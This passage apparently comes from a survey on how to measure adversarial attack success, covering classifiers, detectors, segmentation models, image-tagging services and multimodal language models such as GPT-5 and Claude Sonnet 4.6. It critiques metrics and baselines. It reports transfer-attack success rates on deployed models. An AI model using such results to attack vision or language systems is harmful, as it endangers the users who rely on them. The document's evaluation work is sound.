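Each wrong answer matches exactly one of the K − 1 classes the evaluator could have chosen. The formula holds even if most errors go to the same label, because that label's many hits are averaged with the other labels' few hits.

*Any Target Can be Offense* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) provides a rare check on the formula by reporting targeted success on unaltered ImageNet photographs. Zhang and colleagues measured 74.6% accuracy for an ImageNet ResNet-50, which is an error rate of 25.4%, so the formula predicts targeted success of 0.025%. Sun and colleagues measured 0.03% for ResNet-50 and an average of 0.02% over eight classifiers. Random guessing would give 0.1%.

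For a single chosen class, the evaluator has to measure the baseline, since errors may heavily favour some labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not choose the "dominant labels" that their universal perturbations produced. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) reports that untargeted universal perturbations generally push most pictures towards the same class. An attacker who happened to choose that class, or who chose it after seeing the results, could report high targeted success even though the attack was untargeted.

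*FG-UAP* (2022) found that the classifier's most common label after the attack was the one it gave to the perturbation alone. This suggests a quick preliminary check for universal perturbations, which is to classify the perturbation alone and see whether the predicted label is the target class.

Inkawhich and colleagues report no noise baseline for targeted success, and their results for clothing show why one would help. With a musical instrument as the stand-in, the output-based attack produced "clothing" on 8.0% of photographs in Test 1 and 8.5% in Test 2. The feature-based attack produced it about as often, on 8.9% and 8.2%, even though it caused far more errors overall (42.5% and 43.8%, compared with 24.8% and 27.2%). The target models may simply tend to classify disturbed pictures as clothing. If random noise also produced "clothing" 8% of the time, neither attack's targeting would have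 had any effect.

An evaluator can run three comparisons on the same starting pictures, with the same budget and the same chosen class:

- random noise, which shows where the target's errors go when the disturbance has no pattern;
- an untargeted attack, which shows where they go when the disturbance is strong but has no chosen class;
- the targeted attack with an unrelated stand-in, which shows how much the choice of stand-in contributes.

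The targeted rate's margin over the highest of the three is the part that aiming can explain.

### Specifying the target with an example picture

A stand-in class must be one of the source model's classes. *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi, 2025) removes this requirement by letting the attacker specify the target class with an example picture. Its attack, CD-MTA, uses a generator that takes the photograph to be altered and an example picture, such as one of an albatross. The generator learns to give the altered photograph internal features like those of the example, without using class labels in its loss. The attack uses a perturbation budget of 16.

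The success measure is the share of altered pictures that the target model assigns to the example's class, averaged over all the target's classes, which keeps researchers from picking only promising pairs. Gonçalves and colleagues trained the generators on ImageNet and tested them on the same seven other datasets that Zhang and colleagues used.

They compared CD-MTA with two earlier attacks. GAKer, from Sun and colleagues, also takes an example picture, while CGNC takes a written description of the class. In the table, the source is ResNet-50, and the bird target is also built on ResNet-50. The values in the "no attack" column are only estimates for these classifiers, because they come from applying the formula above to the clean accuracies that Zhang and colleagues measured.

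| Target | Guessing (1/K) | No attack (estimate) | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 0.5% | 0.06% | 0.54% | 1.14% | 9.07% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 0.26% | 1.00% | 0.82% | 4.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.7% | 9.86% | 3.60% | 11.76% |
| STL-10 | 10% | 2.5% | 10.24% | 3.90% | 6.69% |
| SVHN | 10% | 0.4% | 9.87% | 2.00% | 19.26% |

CD-MTA's success rate on birds was between 5.9% and 12.8% across all three sources and all three bird classifiers, which is clearly above chance. A disturbance that did not depend on the example picture would average only 1/199, or 0.5%, even if it made every answer wrong. On cars and aircraft, CD-MTA's rate ranged from 4.8% to 21.1%. These rates are modest, but they cover every class, whereas the much higher rates from Inkawhich and colleagues cover selected classes.

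The ten-class results are harder to interpret. A disturbance that ignores the example can score at most 1/9, or 11.1%, when classes are equal in size. CD-MTA scores well above that limit on SVHN (19.26%) and barely above it on CIFAR-10 (11.76%). Its 6.69% on STL-10 is below the guessing rate but more than twice the estimate for no attack. A disturbance that ignores the example would score about the same if it had a 60% error rate. Gonçalves and colleagues do not report error rates for these tests, so it is unclear whether the STL-10 attack moved predictions toward the target class or only caused errors.

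CGNC scores higher than CD-MTA on STL-10, but this may come from how the pictures were paired with requested classes. CGNC's scores on the five targets in the table are all close to 1/K. An attack that ignores the requested class gets exactly that score if the evaluator requests every class for each picture, including the picture's own. Gonçalves and colleagues report always pairing pictures from different classes. Under that rule, an attack that ignored the request would need an error rate of almost 89% to match CGNC's 9.87% on SVHN, which seems unlikely for an attack with so little control over the answer. If CGNC's test did include each picture's own class, its scores are not comparable with the other two columns.

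Gonçalves and colleagues also trained the generators on 200 ImageNet classes and used the other 800, which the generators had not seen, as target classes. C-GSP, an earlier method that takes a class label instead of a picture, scored 0.10% with VGG-19 as the source model and DenseNet-121 as the target model. That is the rate expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. In the same test, GAKer scored 13.33% and CD-MTA scored 20.09%.

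Here, "unseen" means unseen by the generator during training. The source classifiers were pretrained on ImageNet, which includes the 800 classes, so this test does not show what happens when the source lacks the target class. The tests on other datasets come closer to showing this, although some of the bird species overlap with ImageNet classes. Gonçalves and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier "cross-domain" targeted attacks, which trained their generators using a classifier already trained on the target's dataset.

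They also used random noise as a baseline for which classes the wrong predictions fall into. They altered 40,000 images, targeting only unseen classes, and kept those that the target model misclassified. With noise, about 20% of the wrong predictions were among the 200 training classes, which make up 20% of the 1,000 classes. With CGNC and GAKer, the figure was about 30%, which suggests these attacks partly steered images towards classes they had learned. CD-MTA's figure was close to that of noise. This baseline covers a group of classes, but an evaluator could apply the same method to a single chosen class.

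Some averages and comparisons in this literature need checking against the individual results. Sun and colleagues report that GAKer, trained against ResNet-50, succeeds on 16.40% of pictures for unknown classes, averaged over eight classifiers. That average includes ResNet-50 itself, where the rate is 41.69%. The average over the other seven is 12.8%.

With VGG-19 as the source, Gonçalves and colleagues list GAKer's success as 2.28% on the classifier ViT and 10.20% on the classifier DeiT. Sun and colleagues' results give 0.51% for ViT and 2.55% for DeiT, while 2.28% is the rate for CLIP and 10.20% is the average over all eight classifiers. This apparent copying error makes CD-MTA's lead on DeiT look like 2 percentage points instead of nearly 10.

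Where the example picture comes from can also matter. Gonçalves and colleagues took their examples from the target dataset's own evaluation pictures, which share its typical framing and image quality. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (2025) instead used examples from Caltech-256 to target 16 classes that Caltech-256 shares with ImageNet. Success was mostly lower than with examples from the same dataset, although using several examples per class reduced the gap. An attacker who has only a photograph of an albatross from the web may therefore do worse than the published bird results suggest.

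## Measuring success on detectors, segmentation models and models that answer in words

A classifier gives each picture one label, so the evaluator only has to decide whether that label counts as a success. Detectors, segmentation models and models that answer in words can be partly right. An attack can spoil three of a detector's boxes and leave the fourth in place, or make a segmentation model miss a bird's wing but still mark its body. A model that answers in words may switch from "a herring gull" to "a seabird", which is vaguer but still true. The evaluator needs a rule for partial damage for each kind of output, and different rules can rank the same attacks in opposite orders.

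### Average precision, one box at a time

A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. To check a box, the evaluator divides the area shared by the predicted and true boxes by the total area the two cover. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU). A box usually counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU is at least 0.5. Each true object can match only one box, so a second box on the same object counts as a false alarm.

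The evaluator then sorts the boxes by confidence and works down the list. After each box, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. Average precision (AP) is precision averaged over all recall levels from 0 to 1. Many benchmarks use interpolated precision, which replaces the precision at each recall level with the highest precision at that level or any higher one.

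Suppose a test set contains four gulls and the detector finds them all with no false alarms, so its AP is 1.0. The table shows three possible effects of an attack.

| Case | Boxes from most to least confident | Interpolated precision at recall 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4 correct | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 |
| Two lowest-ranked gulls lost | 2 correct | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
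| Four false alarms ranked above the gulls | 4 false, then 4 correct | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Four false alarms ranked below the gulls | 4 correct, then 4 false | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 |

When the false alarms come first, precision is 1/5 at the first gull, then 2/6, 3/7 and 4/8. The highest of these is 0.5, so interpolation gives 0.5 at every recall level. Without interpolation, the AP would be 0.37.

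An AP of 0.5 can therefore mean that the detector missed half of the gulls, or that it found every gull and also reported four that do not exist. If the false alarms have lower confidence than the real gulls, the AP doesn't fall, although a user who sees every box would see the same eight boxes whatever their confidence.

Boxes in the wrong place can lower AP even more. Moving a box sideways by a third of its width reduces its IoU with the original position to exactly 0.5. If an attack moves all four boxes slightly further, each becomes a false alarm, each gull counts as missed, and AP falls to zero. Some benchmarks soften this cut-off by averaging AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Four boxes with an IoU of 0.57 would score 1.0 at the 0.50 threshold but 0.2 on this average, because they pass two of the ten thresholds.

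Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes, often written on a scale of 0 to 100. It can stay high even when a detector fails completely on one class. If a detector has an AP of 60 on each of ten classes and an attack makes it miss every pedestrian, its mAP falls only from 60 to 54.

These ambiguities also occur in published results. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) attacked a detector that finds ships in radar images. One earlier attack, DPatch, lowered mAP from 97.9 to 90.4, while another, RobustDPatch, lowered it to 92.2. But the detector missed more ships under RobustDPatch (8.7% versus 6.5%) and raised nearly three times as many false alarms. This is probably because missed ships and false alarms are counted at one confidence cut-off, while AP depends on the whole ranking.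 With only 100 test images, chance may also play a part.

Their own attack lowered mAP to 37.2, but it had an advantage because they used the ships' true positions to place its patches and put the rival patches at random.

### Overlap scores for segmentation

A segmentation model labels every pixel, and the usual score is again an IoU. The IoU for a class is the number of pixels that both the model and the true labelling assign to that class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is the average of these values over classes. The table gives an example for a picture of 1,000 pixels, 100 of which belong to a bird and the rest to the background.

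| Case | Bird IoU | Background IoU | mIoU | Pixels labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Half of the bird labelled background | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 95% |
| 100 background pixels labelled bird | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 90% |
| Whole bird labelled background | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 90% |

The attack that erases half the bird gets almost the same mIoU as the one that doubles its size. This score doesn't depend on confidence, so false bird pixels always lower it, whereas low-ranked false detections can leave AP unchanged. Pixel accuracy is even less informative here because it is 90% both when the bird is doubled in size and when it is erased completely.

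An evaluator who wants to know what went wrong has to count each kind of error separately. In their survey, Guo and colleagues list suitable measures, including the share of objects that disappear completely and the increase in false detections for detectors, and the accuracy of object boundaries for segmentation models. An evaluator worried about hidden pedestrians would choose the disappearance rate, and one worried about a car braking unnecessarily would count the false detections.

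Some segmentation models also need a prompt that specifies which object to outline, and the type of prompt can greatly change the result. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack on SAM3, which accepts a point, a box or a short phrase. On one set of YouTube videos, the attack lowered mIoU from 85.3% to 6.3% with point prompts, but only from 88.3% to 39.6% with box prompts.

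A box prompt already shows roughly where the object is. If a bird fills 60% of its box, a program that marks the whole box as bird gets an IoU of 0.6 without using the image. That program's score is therefore a better floor than zero for box prompts.

### Boxes that fail the test but still find the pedestrian

An adversarial patch is a pattern that covers only a small part of the picture but can change the pixels there as much as the attacker likes. Printed and worn or stuck on an object, it could hide a person from a car's detector. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, argue that the usual measures overstate this danger in two situations:

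- The patch breaks one box into several smaller ones. Each overlaps the pedestrian, but none reaches an IoU of 0.5, so the evaluator counts several false alarms and one missed person.
- The detector draws a single box around part of the pedestrian, such as the upper body. Its IoU is too low, so it also counts as both a false alarm and a miss.

In both situations mAP falls, but the detector has still detected someone in the car's path, and the car should slow down or stop. The attack success rate (ASR) used in some patch studies has the same weakness. It is the share of people for whom no box passes the IoU test, so a person with a box around only their shoulders counts as hidden.

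Cao and colleagues propose the Practical Attack Success Rate (PASR) instead. A person counts as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps that person's box at all. An image counts as a success if at least one person in it is hidden, and PASR is the share of successful images. They leave out images in which the detector found nobody before the attack. They also treat the detector's output on clean images as the ground truth, so their mAP starts at 100 and measures agreement with that output.

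They trained patches on ordinary photographs of people, using one source detector at a time, and tested them on other detectors and on driving datasets. They compared their attack, P³A, with an earlier one, T-SEA. The table gives four of the results on the detector YOLO v3, chosen because the measures lead to different conclusions about them.

| Attack | Source detector | mAP after attack | ASR | PASR |
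|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | YOLO v2 | 32.2 | 52.3% | 36.2% |
| T-SEA | YOLO v4-tiny | 35.1 | 56.0% | 47.9% |
| T-SEA | SSD | 37.4 | 58.2% | 55.7% |
| P³A | YOLO v4-tiny | 40.6 | 56.0% | 56.7% |

A lower mAP means a stronger attack, so mAP and PASR rank these four patches in exactly opposite orders. For the two patches made with YOLO v4-tiny, T-SEA is stronger by mAP, P³A is stronger by PASR, and the two are equal by ASR. But mAP and PASR usually agree on which method is stronger. P³A beats T-SEA in 61 of the 64 combinations of source and target detector by mAP, and also in 61 by PASR.

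Across seven driving datasets, P³A had an average PASR of 47.7% with YOLO v2 as the source, compared with 35.9% for T-SEA. With YOLO v4-tiny as the source, P³A averaged 58.9% and T-SEA averaged 45.9%.

PASR can be higher than ASR, the measure it replaces. It is slightly higher in the last row of the table. On the driving datasets, T-SEA with YOLO v3 as the source has an average ASR of 46.2% and a PASR of 50.6%. This can happen because PASR combines a stricter test for each person with a looser test for each image. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of hiding each person, independently of the others. It then hides at least one person, and so succeeds, in 20% of images with one person, 49% of images with three and 67% of images with five. A dataset of crowded streets will therefore give a higher PASR than one of quiet roads, even if the patch works equally well on each pedestrian.

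An evaluator can remove this effect by reporting the share of people with no overlapping box. This share can't exceed ASR, and the difference would show how much of ASR comes from badly placed boxes.

The no-overlap rule can also miss dangerous failures. In a crowd, a box around one pedestrian may slightly overlap another whom the detector has lost, and the rule then counts the second pedestrian as detected. A box around only someone's head and shoulders also counts as a detection, but it may lead a car to misjudge how far away the person is. How much overlap a car needs depends on the software that uses the boxes, so the choice between thresholds of 0 and 0.5 partly rests on assumptions about that software. Reporting the success rate at several thresholds would let readers choose their own.

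A patch also needs its own noise baseline, because covering part of a person makes them harder to detect whatever the pattern. A patch of random colours with the same size and position works as this baseline.

### One set of images, eleven models

In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) tested attacks across two driving tasks, using six object detectors and five instance segmentation models, which outline each object separately. Both kinds of model produce a ranked list of objects, so Chen and colleagues scored them all with mAP. They altered 1,000 street photographs against each model in turn, with a perturbation budget of 16, and tested every model on every altered set.

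The next table shows the effect of images made against one detector, Faster R-CNN. Its backbone, the part of the network that turns the picture into features, is ResNet-50. A task-specific part then turns those features into boxes or outlines. The relative drop is the fall in score divided by the clean score, as with accuracy.

| Model tested | Task | Backbone | Clean mAP | mAP after attack | Relative drop |
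|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (the source) | Detection | ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.18 | 99% |
| RetinaNet | Detection | ResNet-50 | 28.7 | 2.2 | 92% |
| Mask R-CNN | Segmentation | ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 1.5 | 92% |
| GCNet | Segmentation | ResNet-50 | 20.1 | 1.7 | 92% |
| Faster R-CNN | Detection | ResNet-101 | 30.3 | 7.5 | 75% |
| RetinaNet | Detection | ResNet-101 | 29.2 | 7.7 | 74% |
| Mask R-CNN | Segmentation | ResNet-101 | 20.5 | 4.2 | 80% |
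| GCNet | Segmentation | ResNet-101 | 20.7 | 4.2 | 80% |
| RetinaNet | Detection | PVT | 29.8 | 12.8 | 57% |
| Mask2Former | Segmentation | Swin-T | 21.0 | 9.4 | 55% |
| Faster R-CNN | Detection | Swin-T | 31.8 | 17.0 | 47% |

How much a model's score drops under attack depends more on its backbone than on its task. Segmentation models with the source's backbone lose 92% of their score, while a detector with the source's design but a different backbone, Swin-T, loses 47%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more for transfer than the rest of the design.

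The Swin-T models complicate this explanation. When Chen and colleagues made the images against Mask2Former, the Faster R-CNN with the same Swin-T backbone lost only 30% of its mAP. The four segmentation models with ResNet backbones lost 32% to 36%, so the models that shared Mask2Former's task were damaged slightly more than the one that shared its backbone. But the attack was less effective on its own source, leaving Mask2Former with an mAP of 2.8, so it may have been too weak to show the effect of a shared backbone.

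Chen and colleagues fine-tuned all eleven models on the same driving dataset, BDD100k, so even models with different backbones shared training data. Models with the same backbone may also have started from the same pretrained weights. To separate the effect of the architecture from that of the weights, an evaluator could train two ResNet-50 models from different random starts, one for each task, and repeat the attack. The results table also has no row for random noise, so noise of the same size as the attack's perturbation might cause some of the 47% to 57% drop on models with unrelated backbones.

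Transfer in the opposite direction looks weaker. Images made against Mask R-CNN lower the mAP of the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN from 30.2 to 8.8, a relative drop of 71%, compared with 92% the other way. But the detector lost more points, 21.4 against 18.3, because the segmentation model had only 19.8 to lose. The segmentation model therefore looks like the better source when we compare points and the worse one when we compare relative drops.

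A low mAP can also hide different failures. Under the attack on Faster R-CNN, mAP fell almost to zero for both that detector and Mask R-CNN, but Chen and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN reported many more objects, especially riders and motorcycles.

### Comparing damage across tasks

A paper that tests one attack on a classifier, a detector and a segmentation model will report a fooling rate, a fall in mAP and a fall in mIoU. These measure different things, although all three look like percentages. The fooling rate counts the images whose predicted label changes, even when the change is harmless. mAP is based on the area under precision-recall curves, and mIoU is the share of pixels that overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes.

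Suppose an attack makes every model useless on half of the pictures and has no effect on the others. The fooling rate is 50%. A detector with a clean mAP of 30 loses about 15 points, and a segmentation model with an mIoU of 80% loses about 40. The damage is the same in each case, but ranking the models by these numbers would make the detector look the most robust. The average of the three numbers, 35, has no meaning, and it would rise if someone replaced the detector with a more accurate one.

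Dividing each drop by the clean score solves this problem. The detector and the segmentation model have both lost about half their score, and so has a classifier whose accuracy drops from 70% to 35%. The relative drop is therefore more useful than the drop in points when models start from different levels.

The relative drop doesn't put the tasks on a common scale, however. If an attack moves every box and segmented region sideways by slightly more than a third of its width, the detector's mAP at the usual IoU threshold falls to zero, a relative drop of 100%. The IoU of a rectangular region only halves, and a classifier's answer may not change at all.

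Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Task Gap*, report relative drops in performance across tasks. They call the relative drop an "attack success rate", although it isn't a share of attacked pictures. They studied CLIP, which rates how well a picture and a text match, and DenseCLIP, a detector that starts from CLIP's weights. They used a perturbation budget of 8 and measured CLIP's performance by Recall@1, the share of pictures for which the model ranks a correct caption first.

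| Images made against | Detector's mAP (clean 24.0) | Relative drop | CLIP's Recall@1 (clean 46.2%) | Relative drop | Average of the two drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 20.3 | 15.8% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 57.8% |
| Detector only | 0.0 | 100.0% | 42.1% | 9.0% | 54.5% |
| Detector, then CLIP | 5.1 | 78.8% | 0.24% | 99.5% | 89.2% |

The last row is the new attack, and its average is one of the paper's main results. An attack that ruins one task and leaves the other untouched would average 50%, so the average makes even the first two rows look moderately successful. The smaller of the two drops is a clearer measure, at 78.8% for the new attack and at most 21.7% for the six others compared.

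The attacker used both the detector and CLIP to make the images, so the high average does not measure transfer to an unseen model. The tests in which the attacker used only one of them do. Images made against CLIP alone lowered the detector's mAP by 15% to 22%, depending on the attack, and images made against the detector alone lowered CLIP's recall by 9%. Although the two models share a ResNet-50 backbone and the detector began with CLIP's weights, transfer was far weaker than the 92% that Chen and colleagues found between models with the same backbone. Chen and colleagues, however, used twice the perturbation budget.

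Liu and colleagues give the new attack's drop in mAP as 78.8% in two places and 89.8% in a third, for what appears to be the same setting, so readers have to check which figure to use.

The relative drop still includes damage that random noise would have done. If C is the clean score, N the score with noise and A the score after the attack, a noise-corrected drop is

(N − A)/C.

This subtracts the relative drop under noise from the relative drop under the attack. Liu and colleagues report no noise baseline, so we can't calculate the corrected drop from their results. In their test with images made against CLIP, C is 24.0 and A is 20.3. If noise alone had lowered the detector's mAP to 21.0, the corrected drop would be 2.9%, which would be little sign of transfer. If noise had lowered it only to 23.8, the corrected drop would be 14.6%, and nearly all of the damage would come from the attack.

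The noise correction helps to show whether an attack transferred from one task to another at all, but not whether a 15% loss of mAP is worse than a 15% loss of mIoU, because that depends on what people use the two models for. Evaluators can still rank several attacks within each task and check whether the rankings agree.

Researchers have run cross-task tests of this kind since at least 2020, when the dispersion reduction attack appeared. It evens out the activity in a middle layer of an image classifier, so it needs no labels from the target's task. Its evaluation covered classifiers, detectors and segmentation models. Liu and colleagues' comparison includes a related attack from 2021, dispersion amplification, which removed 99.9% of the detector's mAP but only 8.5% of CLIP's recall. Here too, a single average would hide the attack's almost complete failure on one task.

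### Services that return tags

Commercial image-labelling services usually return several tags with confidence scores, drawn from a vocabulary much larger than ImageNet's. If an evaluator counts every change in the top tag as a success, many of the successes will be false. The table shows four new answers for a photograph that the service first tagged "herring gull".

| New answer | What changed | Is it wrong? |
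|---|---|---|
| "Larus argentatus" | Synonym | No |
| "Seabird" | Broader term | No, but less informative |
| "Grey and white gull" | Wording | No |
| "Albatross" | Meaning | Yes |

A comparison of the text alone would count all four as successes. The evaluator needs a list of acceptable tags for each true class, and the length of that list affects the result.

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) built such lists for four services: Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu and Alibaba's Aliyun. They took 20 photographs from each of ten ImageNet classes and made adversarial versions with 180 combinations of source model, training method and attack. For each class, they selected the relevant tags by hand from those a service gave to the clean photographs.

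Mao and colleagues also had to decide which tags to count. AWS tagged one baseball picture as "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. All three could be true, so it would be unfair to mark the service wrong because "Baseball" came third. Mao and colleagues accepted any relevant tag above a minimum confidence, which they set at 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for Baidu and Aliyun. They chose these limits to remove as many uncertain tags as possible without greatly lowering accuracy on clean pictures.

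They then reported two rates for each service. The misclassification rate is the share of altered pictures that no longer receive any acceptable tag for the original class. The matching rate is the share that receive a tag corresponding to the source model's wrong answer. The figures below are averages over all the settings with ResNet source models.

| Service | Minimum confidence | Misclassification rate | Matching rate |
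|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 50% | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| AWS | 50% | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Baidu | 10% | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Aliyun | 10% | 6.4% | 9.7% |

Aliyun has the lowest misclassification rate but almost the highest matching rate. A service can return the right tag and the wrong one for the same picture, and at least 3.3% of the pictures sent to Aliyun must have received both. Whether such a picture counts as a success depends on the attacker's goal. Someone trying to get a gun past a weapons filter needs the right tag to disappear, but someone trying to make a harmless picture trigger the filter needs only the wrong tag to appear.

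Neither rate accounts for the tags the service gave the clean photographs. The misclassification rate includes photographs that already lacked an acceptable tag before the attack, and the matching rate includes those that already had a tag from the other class's list. Applying the same rules to the clean photographs would provide a baseline for each rate.

A longer hand-made list lowers the misclassification rate and raises the matching rate. In their conference slides, Mao and colleagues show part of the list for "engine", which includes "Motorcycle", "Van" and "Race Car". An attack that changes "Engine" to "Van" therefore does not count as a misclassification. But if the source model mistakes some other picture for an engine, the tag "Van" counts as a match.

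The lists can also be too short. They contain only tags that appeared for clean photographs, so a correct synonym that first appears after the attack counts as an error. An evaluator can limit this problem by having someone review every new tag without knowing which pictures were attacked.

The confidence limit also matters, since a fall from 51% to 49% removes a tag on Google but would have no effect on Baidu. Mao and colleagues discourage using these results to compare the services because their lists and limits differ.

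### Models that answer in sentences

Many recent attacks target multimodal language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in free text. The attacker typically alters one picture so that the model describes a different one. Because there is no fixed list of answers, researchers mainly either count how many keywords for the second picture appear in the model's description, or have another language model, called the judge, rate how similar it is to a description of that picture.

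*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced an attack called M-Attack and a scoring method that several later papers follow. Each target picture has a few keywords, and the paper reports how often the model's description matches at least a quarter, at least half or all of them. With three keywords, these thresholds require one, two and three matches. It also reports a success rate based on a judge's similarity score.

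The next table compares these measures for several attacks. FOA-Attack comes from *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025), and M-Attack-V2 from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026). *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) compares earlier attacks with its own, VISTA-Proxy, and is the source of the results for GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of these attacks queries the target while making the images.

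| Attack | Target | One keyword | Two keywords | Three keywords | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | GPT-4o | 82% | 54% | 13% | 95% |
| FOA-Attack | GPT-4o | 92% | 76% | 27% | – |
| M-Attack-V2 | o3 | 91% | 71% | 23% | 98% |
| M-Attack | GPT-5 | 87% | 63% | 24% | 96% |
| VISTA-Proxy | GPT-5 | 88% | 35% | 19% | 93% |
| M-Attack | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79% | 55% | 14% | 81% |
| VISTA-Proxy | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 26% | 16% | 81% |
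| M-Attack | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 4% | 1% | 9% |
| VISTA-Proxy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 24% | 10% | 64% |

M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o is 95% when the judge decides and 13% when all three keywords have to appear. The model's descriptions therefore usually resembled the target picture in some way but seldom included every main element.

The choice of measure can also decide which attack looks better. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, M-Attack and VISTA-Proxy tie at 81% according to the judge, but M-Attack gets two keywords into the description about twice as often, a gap of 29 points. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested 100 pairs of pictures, so the sampling error of each rate is at most 5 points and that gap is unlikely to be chance. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, VISTA-Proxy is far ahead by every measure, so that result doesn't depend on the measure used.

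A judge usually returns a similarity score between 0 and 1, and the researchers choose a threshold, the lowest score that counts as a success. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy set it at 0.3. Suppose the judge gives ten descriptions scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The success rate is 80% with a threshold of 0.3 and 20% with a threshold of 0.7. A threshold of 0.3 might accept "an old boat on a lake" when the target picture shows a rusty metal object half under water. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) gives results at both 0.3 and 0.7, which lets readers see how much of the success depends on loose matches, though publishing every score would be better.

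*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment* uses GPT-4o as the judge, while the paper on M-Attack-V2 uses GPT-6.1 Sol. Two judges may score the same pair of descriptions differently, so a difference of a few points between these papers could come from the judge. Researchers can avoid this by saving the target model's descriptions from every attack and scoring them all with one judge.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared their judge with people on 300 samples. The two agreed on 93.7% of them, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81. This is good evidence that, at a threshold of 0.3, the judge accepts mostly the same descriptions as people do. It doesn't show that the descriptions match the target closely, since people can also accept a loose resemblance.

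The rules for keyword matching vary as well, even among three papers that all call the result a keyword matching rate. In M-Attack's method, people choose the keywords. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment*, GPT-4o extracts nouns from the target's description, and a match requires the same noun or a WordNet synonym. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy ask GPT-4o whether the description mentions or implies each keyword. This is looser, because "a harbour at dawn" could imply "boat" without containing a synonym for it.

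Some keyword matches happen by accident, because words such as "person" or "table" fit many pictures. The weakest attacks in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's comparison give a rough idea of how often. On GPT-5, the seven weakest (counting variants of one attack separately) match at least one keyword for 3% to 8% of pictures, and the judge accepts 2% to 6%. Scoring the clean pictures against the same keywords would measure the accidental match rate directly. This rate matters most when an attack's success rate is low, such as M-Attack's 11% on Claude.

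These measures check only whether the chosen content appears. A description such as "a gull standing next to a rusty boat" could match the target's keywords even though it still mentions the original gull. An evaluator can also apply Mao and colleagues' two rates here by scoring each description once for the original content and once for the chosen content.

Free text also varies without any attack. A model may describe the same photograph as "a gull on a pier" and then as "a white bird by the sea", so an untargeted test that counts any change in wording would record successes on unmodified pictures. Evaluators can measure this variation by submitting each clean picture twice and scoring the second description against the first, with the same judge and threshold used for the attack. If the judge finds a difference in meaning for 10% of clean pairs, an untargeted attack with a 12% success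 rate has had very little effect beyond normal variation.

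## Reporting a result and judging a published claim

Bird classifiers, object detectors and models that answer in sentences need different success measures, but readers need much the same information to judge any of the results. The table lists the minimum information to report.

| Item | What to state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Success measure | The exact formula and its denominator | "Fooling rate" alone has at least four meanings |
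| Scores | The clean score and the score after the attack, on the same images | An error rate after the attack includes mistakes the target made anyway |
| Noise baseline | The same measure under random noise, with the kind of noise | Any disturbance of that size may do some damage |
| Budget and resolution | ε on the 0 to 255 scale, the image size, and the typical size of the change | The same ε can allow very different changes |
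| Tries | Altered versions per image, and any queries to the target | More tries raise the success rate |
| Models | The exact weights of the source and the target | Two models with the same name can differ in robustness |
| Overlap | Shared classes, duplicate images and pretraining, or "unknown" | Success may depend on what the models have in common |
| Separate results | One figure per dataset and target, before any average | One easy target can carry an average |
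| Uncertainty | The number of test images, an interval, and the number of training runs | Small differences may be chance |

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* points out that torchvision, a library of pretrained models, now offers more robust weights for its ResNet networks, so the name "ResNet-50" alone no longer identifies a target model. It also recommends saving the altered images as ordinary files before testing, because a real attacker usually has to submit a file. Rounding to whole pixel values changes each value by at most 0.5, which matters little with a budget of 10. JPEG compression discards fine detail and may weaken an attack more, so the file format belongs in the report too.

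For a classifier, the evaluator should publish the five counts of what happened to the test photographs, for both the attack and random noise. The first row below repeats the bird example, and the second gives invented counts for random noise on the same 1,000 photographs.

| Disturbance | Right to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Same wrong label | Another wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
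| Attack | 600 | 100 | 40 | 140 | 120 |
| Noise | 640 | 60 | 20 | 200 | 80 |

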